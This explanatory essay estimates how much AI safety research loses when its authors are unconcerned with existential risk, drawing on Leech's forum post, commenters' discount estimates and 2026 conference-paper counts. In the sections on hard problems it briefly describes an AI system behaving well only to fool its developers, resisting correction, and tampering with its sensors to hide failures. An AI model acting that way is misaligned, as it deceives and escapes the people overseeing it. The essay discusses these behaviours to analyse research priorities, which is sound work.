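# How much AI safety research loses when it is done without concern for existential risk, and whether academic work can be redirected

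## The question and the terms it needs

AI safety is the research field that aims to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing harm. Its topics range from medical software that misreads scans from an unfamiliar machine to the possibility that a future system, more capable than its makers, permanently escapes their control. Some researchers entered the field because they were concerned about such an escape. They built their own intellectual ecosystem, mostly outside universities, which rid them of academia's baggage and perhaps, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, some of its strengths. By a 2026 count, most AI safety papers now come from people with no visible tie to that ecosystem's organisations. These people study robustness, transparency or fairness out of scientific interest, because a company needs a working product, or because the topic is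 good for a career. It is disputed whether, and by how much, their work also lowers the chance of a catastrophe they did not have in mind.

Gavin Leech's *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020) is a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In a 2020 comment on the post, "Vojta" asked how much less useful someone's work on a relevant topic would be if they did not know that AI could be an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. His example of a relevant topic was embedded agency, the theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about. He was very uncertain, writing that the loss might be merely 10% but that he would not be too surprised by 98%. He gave no data or calculation for either figure.

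The signature is only a first name, so the attribution is an inference, though a safe one. Leech thanks Vojta Kovařík for comments on the post, and Kovarik (his own spelling on the forum) describes himself in his profile there as an "AI alignment and game theory researcher". On LessWrong, a related forum, he gives his original background as mathematics and game theory, and he was still posting alignment research in August 2026.

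A 10% loss leaves 90% of the work's value and a 98% loss leaves 2%, so the work is worth 45 times as much under his lower figure as under his higher one. A department of fifty people who know nothing of the risk would do as much to reduce it as forty-five people who work with the risk in mind if the loss is 10%, but only as much as one such person if the loss is 98%.

Kovařík saw this as the main potential argument against the usefulness of academia, but he did not conclude that anyone should ignore academia. He reasoned that if the loss is large, getting academics to do the research for the right reasons would bring "huge gains". That follows only if the lack of those reasons itself causes the loss, a condition he did not state. People who worry about existential risk may also differ from other researchers in training, temperament or whom they talk to every day, and persuading a university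 researcher to share the worry would not change those things. It also matters how hard it is to change someone's reasons, and what method is used. Kovařík recommended Victoria Krakovna's list of cases of specification gaming, in which an AI system meets the letter of its objective but defeats the purpose, and added that he did not mean screaming that everybody will die tomorrow.

### Existential risk and alignment

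A disaster can be terrible without being existential. Survivors of a pandemic that killed hundreds of millions of people could rebuild, but humanity could not recover from extinction or a permanent loss of control over the future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that anyone who cares about welfare in the long run should ask above all whether an action raises or lowers existential risk. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* reports this view and builds it into its own scoring of problems. Someone who accepts it will care a great deal about a small change in the probability of extinction, and less about many harms that occupy most researchers, regulators and companies.

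Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, including when it is more capable than they are. Most of the difficulty lies in that case. Developers can check a weak system's answers and correct its mistakes, but they may be unable to check the plans of a system that understands more than they do. If that system resists correction, they may not get a second attempt.

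Many researchers in the risk-focused organisations concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system with human-level ability across most tasks, because they do not think weaker systems are directly tied to existential risk. Leech notes an exception that Andrew Critch and David Krueger raised: an AI system could be unstoppable without being human-level in every respect. If systems descended from present ones could become unstoppable, a method for controlling present ones is more likely to help reduce the risk, even if its inventor wanted only a more reliable product.

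### The motivation discount

Research is risk-motivated if its authors chose and shaped it in order to reduce existential risk. The motivation discount compares such research with the rest:

**discount = 1 − (value per unit of work without the motive ÷ value per unit of work with it)**

In this report, "value" means only how much research helps reduce existential risk. A paper that makes hospital software safer may help patients a great deal and still have close to zero value in this sense. The unit can be a year of one researcher's time.

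| Discount | Where the figure comes from (2020) | Share of value left | Years of work that equal one risk-motivated year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Kovařík, low guess | 90% | 1.1 |
| 80% | Leech, set high for the sake of argument | 20% | 5 |
| 98% | Kovařík, high guess | 2% | 50 |

If the missing motive causes the whole loss, the last column also gives the factor by which a researcher's work becomes more valuable once they acquire the motive. At a 10% loss, the gain is small and hardly worth a campaign of persuasion. At a 98% loss, the work of one researcher who acquires the motive is worth as much as the work of fifty who don't.

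The definition allows the discount to be below zero or above 100%. It would be negative if fear of catastrophe made people worse at research. It would exceed 100% if work done without the motive increased the danger, for instance by improving AI capabilities faster than safety. One commenter under Leech's post thought that most mainstream AI research either leaves the balance between safety and capability unchanged or shifts it towards capability. The discount is measured against risk-motivated research as people actually do it, including its dead ends.

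A single figure also hides a lot of variation. Another commenter in the same discussion wanted to separate general improvements to the field, such as better tools and basic models, from work on the alignment problem itself. This commenter expected mainstream research to keep helping through general improvements, but to help less as AI research branches out in directions far from alignment.

### What steers academic research

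Most university researchers choose their own questions, but journals, funders and employers influence that choice through what they reward. In peer review, other specialists advise a journal's editors whether to publish a paper. They look for a new and correct result, supported by a proof or an experiment. To win a grant, a researcher proposes a project to a public agency or a foundation, whose reviewers rank it against other proposals. The grant pays for doctoral students, equipment and computing time. Hiring committees look at a researcher's papers and grants. A young researcher on a contract of two or three years therefore has good reason to prefer a question that will produce a publishable answer before the contract ends.

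Leech, a doctoral student when he wrote, grants that academia has "perverse incentives around publishing tempo, short-termism, and conformity". *The role of academia in AI Safety*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the pressure to publish is useful because it forces researchers to show concrete solutions to concrete problems and provides the feedback that a young field lacks. A commenter named Simon replied that this pressure makes people work on what they can do with current systems and on quick subproblems, while the core difficulties go unexamined.

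Simon and Kovařík both called this goodharting, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone tries to use it for control. The better-known wording, "when a measure becomes a target it ceases to be a good measure", is by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, as *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* explains. A count of papers in respected journals may track a researcher's contribution to knowledge fairly well until careers depend on the count. People then find ways to raise it that add little knowledge. Goodhart did not oppose targets, though. The same essay recalls that he advised on the 1989 New Zealand law that began modern inflation targeting. The reply to Simon defends academia on similar grounds. Its author thought a field that goodharts a little would be closer to the optimum than one that cannot measure much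 progress at all.

Kovařík's comment mentions goodharting and ignorance of the risk together, but they are different problems with different remedies. A doctoral student who works on robustness, the ability of a system to keep functioning when its inputs are noisy or hostile, may never have come across the argument that AI is an existential risk. The argument then cannot help her choose between two experiments, and an hour's conversation about it might change which one she runs.

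Suppose instead that she knows the argument but does not care, because she finds it unconvincing or too remote to weigh against her other aims. Repeating it will do little, but describing the problem differently might connect it with something she already wants, such as a system that does not fail in front of customers.

The researcher may also be as worried as anyone at a risk-focused institute but still run the quicker experiment, because her next job depends on a paper by the spring. Her incentives are the obstacle, since she already takes the risk seriously. Her paper still counts as work without the motive, because concern about existential risk did not shape it. It may be identical to the paper she would have written if she had been unaware of the risk, so it is hard to tell from publications alone whether explaining the risk or providing money would do more good.

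### Where the value goes missing

A researcher who is not concerned about existential risk may choose a topic of low relevance, meaning that the work would do little to reduce that risk even if it succeeded completely. A contributor to the discussion in *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* feared that elite academics would be drawn to "shiny publishable projects" and away from core problems, but thought that academia's numbers and training would make up for some of the loss.

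Research can also lose value after the topic is chosen, through the researcher's assumptions, the test cases, and the decision that a result is good enough to publish. For example, a commenter under Leech's post, who was putting AI models into hospital radiology clinics, complained that most work on explaining AI decisions builds explanations after the fact to raise users' trust. He believed that nearly all of it has very little value for understanding how the models work inside. Someone who fears a system with hidden aims needs that understanding, so work that aims at trust loses value for them even though its topic is nominally relevant.

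The two losses compound. For illustration, if researchers without the motive choose topics 40% as relevant as those risk-motivated researchers choose, and their work within a topic is half as useful, then 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 of the value survives. The discount is 80%, compared with 60% from topic choice alone and 50% from the work within a topic alone.

Kovařík asked about someone who already works on a relevant topic, so his guess of 10% to 98%, taken strictly, covers only the loss within a topic and not the further loss from choosing a poor one. Leech's model filters academic work for relevance before applying the 80% discount, and he was unsure whether the filter already captured part of the benefit of "actually trying to solve the problem". Anyone who applies a discount for both losses to work that has passed such a filter counts the loss from poor topic choice twice.

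### Direct and indirect effort

80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers with a large social impact, met the same difficulty when comparing problems as different as malaria and factory farming. It distinguishes direct effort, which is the work of groups consciously focused on a problem, from indirect effort, which comes from groups that help unintentionally while pursuing their own interests or working on an adjacent problem.

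Its example is ageing. Only a tiny number of institutes try to prevent the causes of physical ageing, and little money goes directly to that research. Far more goes to biomedical research in general, much of which answers related questions or develops methods that ageing researchers can use. 80,000 Hours thinks that most of the progress on preventing ageing probably comes from this broader research, even though it is poorly targeted at the problem.

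So indirect effort can make a large total contribution even at a heavy discount per unit of work. It outweighs direct effort when there is more than 1.1 times as much of it at a discount of 10%, five times as much at 80%, or fifty times as much at 98%. Estimating academia's total contribution therefore requires both the discount and a count of researchers by topic.

80,000 Hours found indirect effort hard to measure and harder still to adjust for usefulness, so it usually counts only direct effort when it assesses how neglected a problem is. It accounts for indirect effort when it estimates how much of the problem a doubling of direct effort would solve, because extra direct effort will achieve less where outsiders have already tried many of the promising approaches. That is a sensible way to rank causes for someone choosing a career, but 80,000 Hours did not try to settle how useful the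 outsiders' work was.

Whether an effort counts as direct or indirect also depends on how the problem is defined. A mathematician who studies alignment because it is interesting works directly on alignment but indirectly on existential risk. Her work may lose very little from the lack of concern for existential risk, since she is already curious about the right question, whereas a radiology company's work on unreliable inputs may lose nearly everything.

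People who have thought about the discount take one of three positions. Leech holds that academia is so large that its contribution is comparable to the risk-motivated field's, even if each unit of its work is worth a fifth as much. His critics hold that research aimed at something else adds almost nothing to the hardest problems, however much of it there is. The first of them replied under his post that alignment "probably requires really focused attention". The third position is that one should judge research by its content rather than its author's motive, so any discount is at most an average over many papers and no reason to mark down a particular one.

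## The case that academia contributes much even at a heavy discount

Many people chose to work on AI safety in the late 2010s because almost nobody else seemed to. 80,000 Hours estimated in 2017 that fewer than 100 people in the world were working on making AI safe. Seb Farquhar's 2018 tally of the field came to $9.09 million, though he noted in a footnote that he had left out anyone who worked on verification, auditing or transparency "for other reasons". Leech writes in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* that numbers like these helped convince him to work on the problem. He later decided they were too low because they ignored the kind of people Farquhar had left out.

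Leech starts from the fact that the risk-motivated field is small even beside a single academic subfield. Some capabilities research also makes present systems safer, and some research on the safety of present systems will also help to align much more capable ones. If both are true, academic AI is so large that it probably contains much useful work that nobody had counted. Leech claims that this work is at least on the same order of magnitude as the risk-motivated contribution. He wanted a lower bound, so he tried to err toward pessimism.

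### The two populations

Leech had several overlapping lists of risk-motivated researchers. I will call these researchers insiders, meaning only that they belong to the risk-focused organisations or share their aim.

About a hundred is a fair estimate of the number of people who were producing research. Ninety-four people had posted on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical alignment research, since late 2018, and Leech knew 37 of them to be full-time. An annual review by Larks covered about 110 researchers who had published in 2019. A discussion group run by 80,000 Hours had 400 members, but almost all were junior, and a directory called AI Watch listed 778 names, with many false positives. Perhaps a third of insiders' work was done at universities, and Leech credited it to the insiders to avoid counting it twice.

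Outsiders are everyone else. Leech put the number of academic computer scientists working on AI at 84,000 to 103,000, so they outnumbered the insiders by 800 or 1,000 to one. Most of their work has no bearing on existential risk, so he needed a way to estimate how much does.

### The relevance filter

Leech calls the safety-relevant share of academic AI work SR and breaks it down as follows:

**SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)**

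C is the share of academic AI work aimed at capabilities, and S is the share aimed at short-term safety, meaning the safety of existing systems. CS is the fraction of capabilities work that also serves short-term safety. Robustness is the standard example, since an unreliable system is both unsafe and a poor product. SL is the fraction of short-term safety work that also serves long-term safety, meaning the control of much more capable systems. The first product covers useful work that began as capabilities research, and the second covers work that began as safety research.

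Leech says that none of the four values is obvious, and he entered his own guesses in an online tool for calculating with uncertain quantities. The numbers below are not his and serve only to show how the formula works. Suppose that 80% of academic AI work aims at capabilities and 2% at short-term safety, while the rest does neither. Suppose also that a tenth of the capabilities work serves short-term safety, and a tenth of short-term safety work serves long-term safety:

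SR = (0.80 × 0.10 × 0.10) + (0.02 × 0.10) = 0.008 + 0.002 = 0.010

One per cent of the work is then relevant, which in a field of 90,000 people equals the work of 900. At an 80% discount, those 900 contribute as much as 180 insiders, more than the hundred or so who existed. Capabilities researchers make four fifths of this contribution because there are so many of them, although only one in a hundred of their projects passes both tests.

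SL appears in both products, so the formula can be written SR = SL × (C × CS + S), and the result is proportional to SL. If SL is 1% instead of 10%, the 900 relevant academics become 90, worth 18 insiders. If it is 30%, they become 2,700, worth 540. Leech's case therefore depends mainly on what he calls the mid-term safety hypothesis, which in its weak form holds that at least some work on current systems will transfer to the alignment of AGI. He also gives a very weak form, in which the work might help indirectly, for example by building the field or convincing sceptics that there is a problem. He accepts that if short-term and long-term safety were two separate classes of problem, relevance would be close to zero. Adding academics would then make almost no difference.

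The formula also has a gap that lowers its estimate of academia's contribution. It counts work toward long-term safety only through its effect on short-term safety, so it has no natural place for theory that bears directly on alignment, such as the work on embedded agency that Kovařík had in mind.

The argument is easier to judge if we ask how large SR must be for the two contributions to match. At an 80% discount, matching a hundred insiders takes 500 relevant academics, or 0.5% to 0.6% of Leech's population. At a 98% discount it takes 5,000, or 5% to 6%, and at a 10% discount about 110, or roughly 0.1%. A reader who doubts all of Leech's inputs can still ask whether one academic AI researcher in 200 does something that bears on alignment. That seems a modest requirement, though whether it is met depends on how strictly the reader interprets "bears on".

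### Whether the filter and the discount overlap

The filter and the 80% discount may count the same loss twice, depending on what SL measures. Suppose that ten of a hundred projects on short-term safety help with alignment, each a fifth as much as an insider's project would. Together they are worth two insider projects. If SL is the share of projects that help at all, it is 10%, and the discount must still be applied to reach that total. If SL is the average share of value that carries over, it is 2%, which already includes the discount. Applying the discount again would give 0.4 of an insider project, a fifth of the correct total.

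Leech did not say which reading he intended. He hoped that the overlap terms would capture the benefit of trying to solve the problem, which suggests the average-value reading, but he still applied the discount. If he counted the loss twice, academia's true contribution is larger than he calculated, so the error doesn't undermine his figure as a lower bound. The error matters more to anyone who uses his 80% to estimate how much is lost when the motive is missing, because SL may already include some of that loss.

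The 80% discount was a deliberately harsh assumption, not an estimate. Leech's impression was that machine learning is a comparatively healthy field and that the right discount is not enormous, though he admitted he had found little direct evidence.

### What the model leaves out

Several omissions make academia look smaller than it is. Leech leaves out the best-known academic centres for safety research, all non-technical research, and all of industry, which published about a tenth as many AI papers as academia. He also ignores academia's access to government money, its influence on students and policy, and its senior researchers, who can train junior ones. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that senior academics might not have useful advice on how to do safety research. His impression was that most people doing such research at universities had advisers without very smart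 thoughts on long-term alignment.

Other omissions make academia look better. The model has no term for harm, even though Leech thought that an additional academic would probably advance capabilities more than alignment. He also mentions two dangers he had not examined, that short-term work might crowd out long-term work and that academics might publish dangerous information. The model also assumes that a thousand researchers are ten times as productive as a hundred and that all universities are equally suited to safety work, though Leech knew that neither is true. Because the model leaves out harms, it can give a strict lower bound only on the helpful part of academia's contribution, not on the net contribution.

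He also cited an analysis in which university researchers had produced perhaps 80% of the insights behind the AI capabilities of the time, and argued that one would need evidence to believe they would fail at alignment once they turned to it. This is a good reason to expect results from academics who aim at alignment, but it gives much less support to the claim that they help while aiming at something else, since most of those insights came from people who were trying to make AI more capable.

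Leech said he was highly confident that academia makes a notable contribution but had little confidence in his particular estimates. His model's outputs ranged so widely that he told readers not to trust the averages, although the low end of the range was above zero. He later commented that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound", and that the model could be extremely useful if anyone replaced the headcount with any measure of productivity on the real problem.

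### Shlegeris's estimate by value

Shlegeris had already suggested something similar in his reply to Leech, where he proposed working backwards from the two groups' total contributions. He thought the risk-motivated side did something like 70% of the work, weighted by value, and concluded that the discount must be much bigger than 80%.

The conclusion needs one more number, which he did not give: how many outsiders there are for each insider. If the insiders produce 70% of the value and the outsiders 30%, the outsiders' total is 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.43, of the insiders' total. Divided among n outsiders for every insider, this gives:

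**value of an outsider's work ÷ value of an insider's work = (0.3 ÷ 0.7) ÷ n**

| Outsiders per insider (n) | An outsider's work as a share of an insider's | Implied discount |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 57% |
| 2.1 | 20% | 80% |
| 5 | 9% | 91% |
| 10 | 4% | 96% |
| 21 | 2% | 98% |

Shlegeris is right that the discount exceeds 80% as long as there are more than about two outsiders for each insider. Its exact size depends on which academics one counts. With all 90,000 academics and a hundred insiders, n is 900 and the discount is 99.95%, but that figure mostly reflects the many who work on topics unrelated to alignment. With the 900 relevant academics of the worked example, n is 9 and the discount is about 95%. Only the second figure is comparable to Kovařík's range, which covers only relevant topics.

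The two men disagree less about academia's total contribution than about the worth of each academic's work. A split of 30 to 70 puts the outsiders' total at a little under half of the insiders', which is still the same order of magnitude, as Leech had claimed. Shlegeris gave a probability of around 30% to Leech being roughly right about the relative contributions. But the 70% share is also an impression. Shlegeris said the comparison was hard to evaluate, and he based his figure partly on Leech's own list of academic successes, which he thought looked weak compared with the insiders' recent work. Leech agreed that weighting by value was clearly better than counting researchers, and asked whether anyone knew of a review of contributions to alignment that would allow it.

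### Indirect effort in every cause

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, accepted Leech's central point but questioned how much it changes. Nearly every cause receives indirect effort, so counting it makes AI safety look less attractive relative to another cause only if AI safety receives proportionally more. Todd thought the effect was larger for causes that appear very small, so AI safety is probably less neglected relative to climate change than it seemed, but perhaps not relative to global priorities research, another tiny field. Similarly, another commenter noted that a huge academic field studies animals and that some of its findings matter for their welfare, but thought it would be odd to conclude that animal welfare is not neglected.

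Leech conceded that the ranking of causes would stay the same if each received the same proportion of indirect help. He still thought the absolute amount was important to people already in the field, who need to know whether thousands of able researchers are about to join them. I think Todd's objection limits how useful the model is for choosing a cause. It does not affect the estimate of how much outside research helps.

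Another objection comes from the commenter who expected mainstream research to help less as AI branches out, and who sketched a model to explain why. In this model, general research helps with a particular problem at first, because better tools and basic theory benefit any nearby problem. Progress later slows in directions outside the field's main interests. Enough general research would eventually solve any problem, but less and less efficiently.

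Suppose a field of 10,000 researchers is split evenly among 100 directions, one of which is close to alignment. The field then grows to 90,000 researchers. If the number of directions grows in proportion, to 900, there are still only 100 people working near alignment. The field contributes no more to alignment than before, so the average researcher's contribution falls to a ninth of what it was, and a discount that started at 80% rises to about 98%. If the number of directions grows only to 300, each has 300 people, and the discount rises to about 93%.

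On this model, academia's past contribution could be large even if its future contribution per person is small, so Leech's headcount would overstate what further growth will bring. The commenter made an exception if alignment became one of the field's main interests, or close to it. Something like this happened to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards the answers people prefer when they compare them. *A genealogy of AI safety* reports that a proxy count of preprints on the method rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. It attributes the rise to the method becoming standard practice and no longer being a safety topic, so the papers are only weak evidence of attention to alignment.

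Adding up contributions also leaves out whether one kind of work can substitute for another. Another commenter under Leech's post pointed out that neglecting one area does little harm if a second can do the same job, but a great deal if both are necessary. If a safe system needs both robustness and alignment, even a large surplus of robustness work cannot make up for too little alignment work. The total value may then depend mostly on whichever area is most lacking, and counting academics does not identify that area.

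### Conference papers up to 2026

The populations have changed a good deal since 2020. A 2025 estimate put the number of full-time technical staff in AI safety at about 600. At an 80% discount, it would take about 3,000 relevant academics to match them. That is 3% to 4% of Leech's 2020 population, though academic AI has also grown since then.

In 2026 a team gathered all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. They had a language model sort the papers by title and abstract into four classes: safety of advanced systems, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities. Safety of advanced systems accounted for 2,328 papers, or 4.2%.

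| Year | Safety's share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

Four topics make up 73% of the safety papers: interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model (657 papers); alignment training (457); adversarial robustness (298); and red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses (286). Scheming and deception have 34 papers, and agent foundations, the theory to which embedded agency belongs, has 27. Control, which means keeping a system from doing harm even if it is trying to, has only 9. If these smaller topics are necessary and the large ones cannot replace them, growth in the total number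 of papers overstates the progress.

The team then searched the full texts for ties to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and had a language model check each match. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such a tie. In 2026, 150 of the 954 whose text the team could retrieve did. Papers with a tie increased thirtyfold, while papers without one went from 4 to 804. This growth matches Leech's forecast, at least in volume. He thought that prestige, imitation of leading researchers and the commercial need for reliable systems might eventually lead academia to surpass the risk-motivated field, and he worried that announcing this too early would discourage investment.

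With 804 papers on one side and 150 on the other, there are about 5.4 outside papers for each inside paper. One can then apply the discounts from 2020:

| Discount | What 804 outside papers are worth, in inside papers | Outside total ÷ inside total |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 724 | 4.8 |
| 80% | 161 | 1.1 |
| 81% | 150 (rounded) | 1 |
| 98% | 16 | 0.1 |

Outside work contributes as much as inside work when it is discounted by about 81%, which is almost exactly Leech's deliberately harsh figure. At Kovařík's low guess for the discount, outsiders contribute nearly five times as much as insiders, and at his high guess, about a tenth as much. Shlegeris's split of 70 to 30, if it still held, would imply a discount of 92%. However, his estimate covers the decade before 2020, and nobody has repeated it for the new papers.

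These figures are only illustrative. A paper may take one person a month or ten people a year, and the comparison assumes that papers by insiders and outsiders take equal work. Because the figures come from conferences, they also leave out the preprints, reports and forum posts in which insiders publish much of their research.

The larger difficulty is that a tie to an organisation is a poor sign of motive. The team searched only the first page and part of the acknowledgements for names on their own list, so they call their count of ties a lower bound. An academic may also worry about existential risk without belonging to anything on the list. Leech had met several academics who were interested in alignment but gave no public sign of it. Conversely, the list includes large company laboratories, whose staff may have other reasons for their work. If a quarter of the 804 outside papers had risk-motivated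 authors, the ratio would fall from 5.4 to 1.7 outside papers for each inside paper, and the point of balance would fall from a discount of 81% to one of 42%.

The classification avoids one problem with Leech's model. It selects papers by topic, which already removes most of the loss from poor topic choice, so the discount has to cover only the loss within a topic, as Kovařík's guess does.

### A count with a broader definition

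The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, finds far more safety research because it defines the field more broadly. Its latest figures cover 2019 to 2024. ETO's *AI safety* lists 11,829 articles with an author at an American organisation, or 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. ETO also lists 459,932 articles on AI of any kind with an author in China, or 25% of the world total, which implies about 1.8 million. Safety thus makes up roughly 3% of AI research. The three conferences accepted 585 safety papers over the same six years, about 1% of ETO's safety total.

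Part of the gap arises because ETO covers English-language research from any venue. The rest comes from its definition, which includes research meant to ensure that AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real use. This covers explainability, bias and noisy data as well as alignment. It excludes research agendas, and a paper whose main contribution is to reframe a problem is less likely to qualify. Insiders have written a good deal of both, so the definition takes in a wide range of ordinary academic work but leaves out some of theirs.

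ETO's count of AI safety articles has grown with each edition. *The state of global AI safety research* gave about 30,000 for 2017 to 2022, and *Still a drop in the bucket* gave about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023, which was then about 2% of AI research. *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* explains that ETO has improved its data on authors' affiliations, so the editions are not strictly comparable. The American share fell from 30% to 21% between the last two editions, which would mean fewer American articles in a larger total, so at least some of the change probably comes from the data. ETO's *Documentation* also warns that the counts rest on statistical models and judgement calls, and leave out research never made public.

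Kovařík's 98% does not apply directly to these 56,000 articles, because many of them have little to do with alignment, so Leech's SL has to be applied first. For a rough comparison, Larks found about 50 paper-sized pieces of risk-motivated work in 2019, which would make 300 over six years at the same pace. At an 80% discount, 1,500 of ETO's articles, or about 3%, would have to bear on alignment to match that output. If risk-motivated researchers averaged five times their 2019 pace, 7,500 articles, or 13%, would have to.

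## The case that research not aimed at existential risk adds almost nothing to the hard problems

Buck Shlegeris's main disagreement with Leech, in a comment on *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, was that research by people who are trying to do something else "will probably end up not being ...". At least two other commenters agreed. The claim covers only some problems, and he was not certain of it. But if academics' work does nothing for a particular problem, even a hundred thousand of them leave it as neglected as it seemed before Leech counted them.

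### What makes a problem hard in this sense

Engineers usually learn what works by building something, watching it fail and building it again. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that this method fails where alignment matters most, because a serious mistake in a system capable of killing everyone would leave nobody to correct it. Whatever developers learn from weaker systems therefore has to carry over to one unlike any they have tested.

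Deception adds to the difficulty. A system may behave well because it has the aims its developers wanted, or because it has worked out that good behaviour will fool them, and the behaviour looks the same either way. Lacking better information, Yudkowsky guesses that deception appears about midway through the series of alignment problems that emerge as systems become more capable. If so, about half of the problems would first appear in systems that can already hide them. If deception instead appeared after 90% of the other problems, only the remaining 10% would first appear in such systems.

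People improving an existing product will rarely run into any of this. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on alignment theory, disputes much of Yudkowsky's list but accepts this part. He writes in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that it will probably be possible to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so ordinary failures will not force anyone to solve it until it is too late. Leech had hoped that the commercial need for reliable systems would bring in more safety research, and it may well do so, but mainly on the failures that customers notice.

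### Yudkowsky on the field and on outsiders

In points 38 to 41 of his list, Yudkowsky says that almost everyone in AI safety is there to work on problems on which they can appear to succeed and publish a paper saying so. He thinks the field makes no real progress and could not recognise progress if someone made it. Giving it a billion dollars would therefore produce mostly noise, which would drown out the little progress that others make. If nobody can sort good work from bad, each new paper makes the good work harder to find, and enough papers could push the motivation discount above 100%, meaning that the research does more harm than good.

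Yudkowsky does not expect distinguished outsiders to help either. People who earn a reputation for genius often do so in fields where results come quickly and are easy to judge. They may have chosen those fields for that reason, and may do less well without the quick feedback. If a funder paid them $5 million each, they would probably still not know what the real difficulties are, and the funder could not judge their work. He makes a partial exception for very talented people, especially in their twenties, who are genuinely interested and have done the reading. He also sees more hope, though not much, in paying for good work after it is done.

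He also puts little faith in persuasion. He says he worked out the dangers without anyone's prompting and finds it hard to feel hopeful about people who waited for a convincing argument. In his view, reading his list and agreeing with it does not make someone a core alignment researcher, because that takes the ability to write the list unprompted.

All this would explain how a large field could achieve very little, but Yudkowsky names no papers and gives no figures. His verdict is also hard to check, because if only a handful of people can recognise progress, other readers cannot confirm that there is none.

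### The drift towards tractable problems

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), alignment researcher John Wentworth describes in more detail how a field might end up like this. He retells the joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth calls the research equivalent "streetlighting" and thinks the large majority of AI safety researchers do it.

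One cause is selection, which Wentworth illustrates by imagining two newcomers to the field. Alice takes up eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when its overseers could not catch a lie. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to governance work. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. He gets small but tangible results, so he carries on and his funders keep paying him. Anyone can see these results, but it is very hard to measure whether they make human survival more likely. The field therefore fills up with people like Bob, whether or not they are working on the important problems.

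The other cause is that individual researchers turn away from the hard problems when they meet them. Carol, who also studies latent knowledge, reaches the central difficulty when she realizes that a system that tampers with its sensors can make a problem undetectable, so she needs a method that doesn't rely on accurate feedback. She sees no way to begin, and within seconds she turns back to something easier. Afterwards she may justify this by saying that the easier version is a useful step, or that it will help with near-term systems, which can then solve the rest. Wentworth thinks that anyone who argues her out of one justification will soon hear another.

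Christiano, who is much more hopeful than either of them, similarly thinks that many projects meant to help with alignment make no progress on the key difficulties. He links this to people's tendency to work on whatever is most tractable and to a lack of concern for the long-term future. He adds that researchers in other fields often pick problems that are just within reach, whereas people picked alignment because it is important, and nobody has made sure that it can be solved.

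Wentworth assumes that most of the field is streetlighting and says he is not trying to convince anyone who disagrees. Two later reviews of *The Field of AI Alignment* show that the question is open. One reviewer accused him of getting checkable facts wrong, such as the technical background of the scholars at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, and thought that much so-called streetlighting is a sensible preference for tractable problems. The other liked the post but believed that people with good enough curiosity and research taste can do great alignment work without directly trying to solve the problem. If so, a mathematician who has never worried about extinction might also do such work.

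It is also awkward to use Yudkowsky and Wentworth in support of a large motivation discount, because most of the people they criticise are insiders. Alice, Bob and Carol all joined the field to work on alignment. The discount compares outsiders with insiders, so it depends on a ratio. If we suppose that all projects that reach a hard problem are equally useful, then:

**discount = 1 − (share of outsiders' projects that reach a hard problem ÷ share of insiders' projects that do)**

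If 5% of insiders' projects and 1% of outsiders' projects reach one of the hard problems, outsiders' work should be discounted by 80% relative to insiders', even though both groups waste nearly all their effort. If the outsiders' share is 0.1%, the discount is 98%. Pessimism about the whole field lowers both shares but doesn't determine the ratio between them. Of the three men, Christiano comes closest to saying that motive itself makes the difference, and he offers no evidence for it.

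*PSA* (2026), by Chi Nguyen and a co-author, restates the view and also puts most insiders in the same position as the academics. It says that almost nobody is working directly on the alignment of superintelligent systems, and lists ARC, probably a newly announced group called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind and some scattered individuals. It describes much of the remaining safety community's work as indirect, without calling that a mistake. A long reply estimated that a few hundred people do direct alignment work, because it included research on present systems whose lessons are likely to last.

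### Explainability research, followed through

Explainability research tries to show why an AI system gave the answer it did. A university team might do it, for example, so that doctors will trust a model that reads chest scans. Such research ought to be a favourable case for Leech, who called transparency the most obvious example of work relevant to capabilities, short-term safety and alignment alike. In a summary he cited, transparency was a core mechanism in six of eleven alignment proposals.

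The team could trace how the model computes its answer, neuron by neuron. A quicker method is to take the finished model and colour in the parts of the scan that most influenced the answer. The radiology commenter, whom Leech addressed as Dan, had this second, after-the-fact method in mind when he wrote under Leech's post that over 90% of the field's work does little to explain how a model works and "thus has no relevance to AI existential safety".

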